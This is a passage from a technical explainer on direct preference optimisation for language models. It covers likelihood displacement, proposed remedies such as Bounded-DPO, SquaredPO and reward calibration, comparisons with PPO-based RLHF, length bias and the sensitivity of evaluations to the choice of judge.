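| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of Sure, Maybe, No, Never |

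Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, a shift from one spelling of Yes to another is benign, but a shift to Yes when the model is being trained to say No instead of Never is catastrophic. Earlier work attributed displacement to long responses, conflicts between training examples, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. None of these is necessary, since the effect also appeared with a single prompt and one-token responses, and in models without that fine-tuning.

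A preferred response can lose probability because of how the network's last layer works. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, and a fixed-length output vector for the token. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden vector in the direction of No's output vector minus Never's. Razin and colleagues prove that the other tokens gain according to how well their output vectors align with this difference. The subtraction removes the large part that No's and Never's vectors have in common. If the vectors recorded only a degree of agreement, say 0 for Never, 1 for No and 3 for Yes, the model would be the one-parameter example above, and Yes would take 84% of the probability.

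For longer responses, they derive a score that predicts displacement from a single pass through the model. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors over all tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w·H_l − H_w·H_w.

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but uses hidden vectors instead. To test it, they trained models on several sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between sets. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, which fits the requirement that its gradient be the longer of the two.

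Displacement made a model less safe in one test from the same 2024 paper. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses with refusals marked as better. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was separating two very similar texts, and probability moved from refusals to compliant responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

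That model is now old, and we can't infer from this result how common the failure is today. But displacement still occurs: Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found a pronounced fall when they trained Gemma-2 on safety preferences with DPO.

### When a fall is an error

A preferred response is only known to be better than the one it beat. If better responses exist, π* may have to lower that response's probability, as it does for B in the running example. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dataset typically contains only two of the enormous number of possible responses to a prompt, so a response at least as good as both very probably exists outside the dataset.

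Likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues define it, can occur even when training reaches the optimal policy π*. Suppose the three pairs in the running example are equally common and β = 0.1. Moving from π_ref to π* lowers the average log-probability of the winning responses by 4.3, because A and B win some comparisons but have almost no probability under π*.

If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy π_ref, any training that changes the policy must lower their average log-probability, taking preferred and rejected responses together. For a new policy π, the expected drop is KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is positive whenever π differs from π_ref.

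A better test is which responses gain probability relative to others. At π*, one response can have gained relative to another only if it has the higher reward. In the one-parameter example, suppose that the preferred and rejected responses have rewards of 1 and 0. If the third response has a reward of 3, then (0.11, 0.04, 0.84) is π*. If its reward is −3, π* is (0.72, 0.27, 0.01), and the same training run has put most of the probability on the worst response.

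### Remedies and what they aim for

Most remedies try to keep the preferred response from falling, without knowing the rewards of the responses that would gain.

The simplest fix adds α times −log π_θ(y_w|x) to the loss, which directly rewards the policy for producing preferred responses. In Razin and colleagues' refusal test, this also prevented the drop, though it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking DPO* that the added term can outweigh the DPO term. At the common settings α = 1 and β = 0.1, it pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. In the running example with equally common pairs, these settings give probabilities of about (0.11, 0.33, 0.55), whereas π* gives C more than 99.99%. The policy mostly imitates the winners in the data, and its J is 1.40 instead of 1.84.

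Yan and colleagues also proposed this term, as well as Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller β for the rejected response than for the preferred one. They call both promising in the toy model but give no figures. On mathematics problems, the model trained with Flex-DPO got 30.1% fully correct and the one trained with DPO got 29.9%, a difference of about four problems in 2,000.

Cho and colleagues limit the influence of the rejected response instead. Their Bounded-DPO replaces π_θ(y_l|x) in the loss with the mixture λπ_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x). The mixture always stays above (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x), so making the rejected response even less probable soon barely reduces the loss. The same lower bound gives a guarantee for a single pair. If training never raises the loss above its starting value, the ratio of π_θ(y_w|x) to the mixture can't fall below its starting value, and π_θ(y_w|x) stays above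 (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w|x). With their recommended λ of ½, the preferred response can still lose up to half its probability.

In a toy test with four prompts and four responses each, DPO raised the probability of some uncompared responses and Bounded-DPO did not. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with DPO, from one run each. But the Bounded-DPO loss does not target the optimal policy π*. For a single pair with one verdict, its minimiser gives the preferred response all the probability. With two responses, a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and both verdicts at their Bradley–Terry rates, its minimiser gives one response a probability of 0.69, while π* gives it 0.73.

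Pipano and colleagues change the penalty for leaving the reference policy. They write it as the sum of π_ref(y|x) f(t) over all responses, where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty objective whose penalty covers only the compared responses. Under that objective, the penalty is lowest when each compared response has about 37% of its reference probability. If an uncompared response has at least as high a reward as every compared response, all the compared responses end at or below that level.

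The lemma describes optima of the faulty objective, but doesn't show that DPO training reaches them. It suggests choosing an f whose minimum is at t = 1 or above, a condition they prove necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2. The implicit reward becomes β(log t)/t, which effectively makes β larger for a response that has lost probability. But this reward peaks at t = e, and beyond that point the loss pushes a preferred response's probability back down.

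When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on summaries for up to four epochs, the probability of preferred responses still fell with SquaredPO, but by less than with DPO. DPO's win rate against the original model dropped from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed at about 51%. This is evidence that SquaredPO is more stable, but it barely improved on the original model.

The next table shows the results of applying three of these losses to the one-parameter example, with β = 1 and unlimited verdicts, 73% of which favour the preferred response. The last two columns show J under each of the two possible rewards for the uncompared response.

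| Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Uncompared | J if its reward is 3 | J if its reward is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| DPO | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 2.07 | −2.99 |
| SquaredPO | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.85 | −1.62 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = ½ | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.25 | −0.58 |
| DPO with added log-likelihood, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.98 | −0.36 |

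The two losses that keep the preferred response's probability from falling do so by making θ negative, which makes the rejected response the more probable of the two. With only one parameter, there is no other way to do it. A language model has more freedom, which Chen and colleagues use by reweighting the two gradients. Their method, reward calibration, scales s_w and s_l so that their contributions to the update have equal length. To a first approximation, the preferred response's probability then can't fall and the rejected response's can't rise. If the gradients point in exactly the same direction, as they do at the start of the one-parameter example, the contributions cancel and the parameters don't change.

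Unlike the other remedies, calibration with exact scaling for every pair keeps training at π* once it gets there, because the pushes from opposite verdicts still cancel. The practical version loses this property because it uses a running average of the scale across pairs. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated run had failed, scoring near chance on a four-option science test. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO trained normally, the gain was 0.5 points.

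The five policies rank in opposite orders in the table's last two columns. Which policy is best depends entirely on the reward of the response that was never compared, and comparisons of the other two can't reveal that reward.

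## Controlled tests with language models

In the toy problems, researchers knew the reward of every response. With a language model, they can choose a stand-in for the true reward, such as a sentiment classifier or a program's unit tests, and use it to score whatever the model writes. These experiments can show whether a failure found in a toy problem with three responses also occurs in a real network, but they tell us much less about whether the network has reached π*.

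### The 2023 sentiment test

The claim that DPO optimises the RLHF objective better than PPO comes from a test in the original DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues gave GPT-2-large the first two to eight tokens of a film review and trained it to continue the review positively. A separate sentiment classifier served as the true reward. It also labelled the training pairs, always marking the higher-scoring continuation as preferred.

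The test used 22 training runs of DPO, PPO and simpler methods at different strengths of regularisation. β ranged from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, and the target KL divergence ranged from 3 to 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps, Rafailov and colleagues measured the average reward and the divergence from the reference policy. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat PPO-GT, a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of those from a learned reward model.

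The PPO-GT result is evidence of a problem with PPO's training, not with its objective. If DPO gets more reward at the same divergence, its J is higher for every β. But PPO-GT used the exact reward to maximise J over the same network, so a fully successful run would have reached a J at least as high as DPO's. Rafailov and colleagues tried both an off-the-shelf implementation and one with normalised rewards and more tuning, and neither reached the best policy the network could represent. Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's worse results to a weak reward model, which had trained for only three epochs. That may explain the ordinary PPO runs, but PPO-GT had no learned reward model.

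Because the better continuation was always labelled the winner, the DPO loss had no finite minimum, and β did not determine where training would end. The test therefore shows that DPO gained reward efficiently as it moved away from the reference policy, but not that training at β = 0.1 led to the regularised optimum for that β.

The test also doesn't show how close DPO came to the best possible trade-off. Suppose half of the reference policy's continuations have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. A policy that drops the zero-reward continuations gets a perfect score at a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. If only one continuation in 20 has a reward of 1, the required divergence is 3.0, the smallest PPO target. A method could therefore beat all the others in the test and still be far from optimal.

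### Weakening GPT-2 on purpose

Shi and colleagues tested their theory of weak reward and policy classes on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 question–answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. For the true reward, or oracle, they used an existing model that scores harmlessness. They trained on 10,000 prompts in three rounds, evaluated on 2,000 others, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

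They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of the network's blocks. They trained only the last block and the output layer for the weak reward model, using a fixed set of safety preferences. The strong reward model was the oracle.

Both methods trained on pairs sampled from the current policy, which makes the DPO here online DPO. For RLHF, Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a squared-error loss that trains the policy's implicit reward gaps to match the reward model's gaps. The gradient of this loss is proportional to the gradient of J for the reward in use, so it is a fair substitute for reinforcement learning, and it avoids much of PPO's instability. With the oracle as the reward, the two methods differ only in that DPO converts reward gaps to win probabilities with σ before comparing them.

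| Reward model | Policy | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Fully trainable | Same optimum, but online DPO follows J less closely as rewards grow | RLHF clearly ahead at the largest reward scale |
| Oracle | Half frozen | RLHF at least as good | RLHF ahead |
| Weak | Fully trainable | DPO at least as good | DPO ahead |
| Weak | Half frozen | Either could win | DPO ahead |

The predictions held, but some of the results have other possible explanations. In the first row, Shi and colleagues multiplied the oracle's scores by 0.4, 1 and 4. Multiplying by 4 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 4, so the policy has to change more during training. If the network can represent that optimum, both methods should eventually reach it, and RLHF leads after three rounds only because it learns faster. Nobody has checked whether the fully trainable network can represent it.

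In the two rows with a weak reward model, the methods also received different information. Online DPO got exact preference probabilities from the oracle for every new pair, while RLHF relied on a reward model trained on a fixed dataset. Even with no frozen layers in its reward model, RLHF might have lost to online DPO. Training the weak reward model on the oracle's preferences would have isolated the effect of its limited capacity.

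A separate experiment tested how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once with labels for the better answer and once with labels for the safer one. The ordinary reward models did better than the DPO models as the dataset shrank. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data, so underfitting does not explain the difference.

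This agrees with the sparse-reward theory, but the experiment did not vary or measure sparsity. Razin and colleagues' explanation, that implicit rewards depend too much on particular tokens, predicts the same result. Shi and colleagues say that they did not tune the training settings extensively.

### Dialogue and code in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024, using Llama 2 for dialogue and Code Llama for programming. Those models are now old, but the study is still useful because the reward in the programming tasks was nearly exact, since it depended on whether a program passed its tests.

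| Test | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness compared with a published model | −2.1 | −2.9 | −3.0 | +1.7 |
| Introductory programming problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition problems solved with ten submissions from 1,000 samples | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

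The last two rows are for a 34-billion-parameter model. For the competition problems, this model was trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on its own attempts. After one epoch, it produced much meaningless code and solved none of the problems. This resembles the toy cases in which probability moved to responses outside the data, though Xu and colleagues did not trace where the probability went. PPO's advantage depended on model size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved with supervised fine-tuning alone.

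Xu and colleagues also studied distribution shift, here a mismatch between the text the starting model was trained on and the responses in the preference data. After DPO, a model first fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. They then fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses from the preference dataset and repeated DPO, which raised the rate to 71.8%. Part of that gain probably came from the fine-tuning itself. The Alpaca model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time before DPO, and the fine-tuned model in the table, probably the second starting point, did so 52.1% of the time.

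Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the rate to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe brought it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% when started from the original Alpaca model, so it was much less sensitive to the starting point. The theory of coverage would suggest this for a method that samples its own responses during training.

PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. On the introductory programming problems, the first version of PPO solved only 18.0%, less than half the rate before training. Normalising the reward signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy raised this to 44.4%. Without these changes, PPO would have ranked below iterative DPO, which solved 34.2%. Updating the reference policy also changes the objective, because the penalty no longer measures divergence from the original model.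 The best PPO policy in this study was therefore trained towards a different π* from that of ordinary DPO.

### What later comparisons add

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes that RLHF with a reward model can outperform DPO if developers tune PPO carefully. Newer results suggest that the starting model matters at least as much. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a dialogue dataset and models from the Qwen and Gemma families to compare DPO with direct optimisation of a reward. The table gives win rates, excluding ties, against each family's original instruction-tuned model.

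| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward after supervised fine-tuning | 73.8% | 75.9% |

When training started from the original models, direct reward training did much better than DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO did better for Qwen but still much worse for Gemma. Most of DPO's success with Qwen came from the fine-tuning, which scored 79.0% on its own. Leaving out ties makes some differences look more certain than they are. When Gemma was trained with DPO from the original model, 507 of its 800 comparisons were ties, so its 47.1% score covers only the other 293.

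Comparisons between DPO and methods that use a reward model rarely give both methods the same information. *DDO-RM* (2026), which introduces a method with an explicit reward model, acknowledges this limitation in its own benchmark against DPO. It recommends comparing its method with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses for both. That would show which method makes better use of a given reward. Testing whether DPO loses something by having no reward model would instead require training DPO and RLHF on the same preference comparisons and accounting for the extra responses RLHF generates.

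### AuxDPO's benchmark scores

AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to correct for a restricted policy class, did well in language-model tests. Gopalan and colleagues compared it with DPO, IPO and DPOP (a DPO variant that penalises falls in the preferred response's probability). They trained models either on part of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

Some of the scores in the table come from answers the model generated. Others show only whether the model gave a listed good answer a higher probability than a listed bad one. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, and RewardBench 2, a set of chosen and rejected responses.

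| Method | Correct answers generated, Llama 8B trained on MMLU-Pro | Correct answers generated, Llama 8B trained on UltraFeedback | Change in MMLU-Pro ranking accuracy, Llama 1B trained on UltraFeedback | Change in RewardBench 2 ranking accuracy, Qwen 0.6B trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% | – | – |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% | +6.3% | −8.2% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% | +14.6% | −8.2% |
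| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% | +4.2% | −6.3% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% | +12.5% | +18.4% |

The generated answers are the more useful evidence, because a model can rank two given answers correctly and still write a third that is wrong. AuxDPO beat DPO by 5 points after training on MMLU-Pro and by 12 points after training on UltraFeedback. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback made the model less accurate in some subjects, including history, where its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6%.

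To test whether a restricted policy class explains AuxDPO's lead over DPO, Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of each model they trained, from a small adapter in the last block to the whole network. They report that AuxDPO was significantly better than DPO when they trained the smallest parts of the model, as their theory predicts. But the scores in the table come from training the whole network, which should be able to fit most of the preference pairs.

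Another explanation is that the auxiliary variables account for part of each preference label. The loss then falls with less change to the policy, which could preserve what the model had already learned. A comparison at equal KL divergence from the starting model would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Length bias

People often prefer longer answers, even when the extra length adds nothing. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), reward models share this bias, and both RLHF and DPO make responses longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues were the first to study the problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They found that DPO exploited length heavily, and linked this to responses outside the training distribution.

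DPO can make responses longer and still recover π*. If labellers prefer longer answers, length is part of the reward implied by their choices, and the regularised optimum should produce longer answers. The effect can be large at the usual values of β. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. That implies a reward difference of 0.2, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 7.4. A developer may not want such a policy, but RLHF with an accurate model of the same preferences would have the same target.

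*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO has a length bias of its own. The implicit reward sums a log-ratio over every token, while an ordinary reward model outputs one number for the whole response. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01, the implicit reward at β = 0.1 rises by 0.1 for a 100-token response and by 0.3 for a 300-token one. The paper's remedy, SamPO, samples the same number of tokens from both responses before computing the loss. SamPO made responses less verbose and improved scores on several benchmarks.

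This dependence on length can distort training, but it does not move the minimum of the DPO loss. The recovery proof requires the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens, so leaving out tokens changes the target. When the proof's assumptions hold, the full sum matches the true reward at the minimum, up to the usual constant, for responses of any length.

Other remedies change the objective or the data. Park and colleagues added a regularisation term and report win rates up to 20% better when they controlled for length. The benefit may depend on the set-up, because in a later comparison by Yang and colleagues, the length-regularised version and DPO had almost the same average response length (1,895 and 1,896) and length-controlled win rate (25.0% and 25.1%). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes LIFT, which adds explicit length instructions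 to the training prompts so that the model learns to follow them.

### Judges that change the ranking

A judge's preference for long answers can change which method appears to win. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO using human judges and GPT-4 with two different prompts. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time with a prompt that specified a concise summary, but only 47% with a simpler prompt about which summary covered the main points better. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

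Correcting for length can also reverse a ranking. On AlpacaEval 2, Yang and colleagues report a raw win rate of 24.6% for DPO and 23.5% for SimPO, whose responses were shorter. After the benchmark's length correction, SimPO led 25.9% to 25.1%.

Changing the judge can affect scores more than changing the training method. Yang and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 as the judge for their additional tests after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4 version they had used. The length-controlled score of their method, CPO, rose from 26.6% to 34.0% at the same γ, while its original lead over DPO had been only 1.5 points. The average response length also differed between the two evaluations, so the judge may not explain the whole change, but scores from the two sets of tests are not comparable.

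### Why the distance to π* is missing

None of these tests measures how far a model is from π*. Researchers can't even calculate J when the true reward is unknown, as in most chat benchmarks.

A known reward makes J measurable, because researchers can sample responses from the model and average their rewards and log-ratios. The remaining obstacle is the partition function. A policy's distance from the optimum is

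β KL(π ‖ π*) = β log Z − J(π),

averaged over prompts. For an ordinary language model, Z has too many terms to compute exactly.

Averaging exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy gives an estimate of Z. The sentiment test and the GPT-2 experiments had a known reward, so they could have included this estimate, but they compare methods instead. The estimate works well if the reference policy often produces high-reward responses, as it may have in the sentiment test.

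Estimating β log Z from samples can fail badly when good responses are rare. Suppose β is 0.1 and one response in a million has a reward of 2, while all the others have a reward of 0. The true value of β log Z is 0.62, but 10,000 samples would miss the good response 99% of the time and give an estimate of zero. A policy with a J of 0.1 would then appear to beat the optimum, although its J is less than a sixth of the true maximum.
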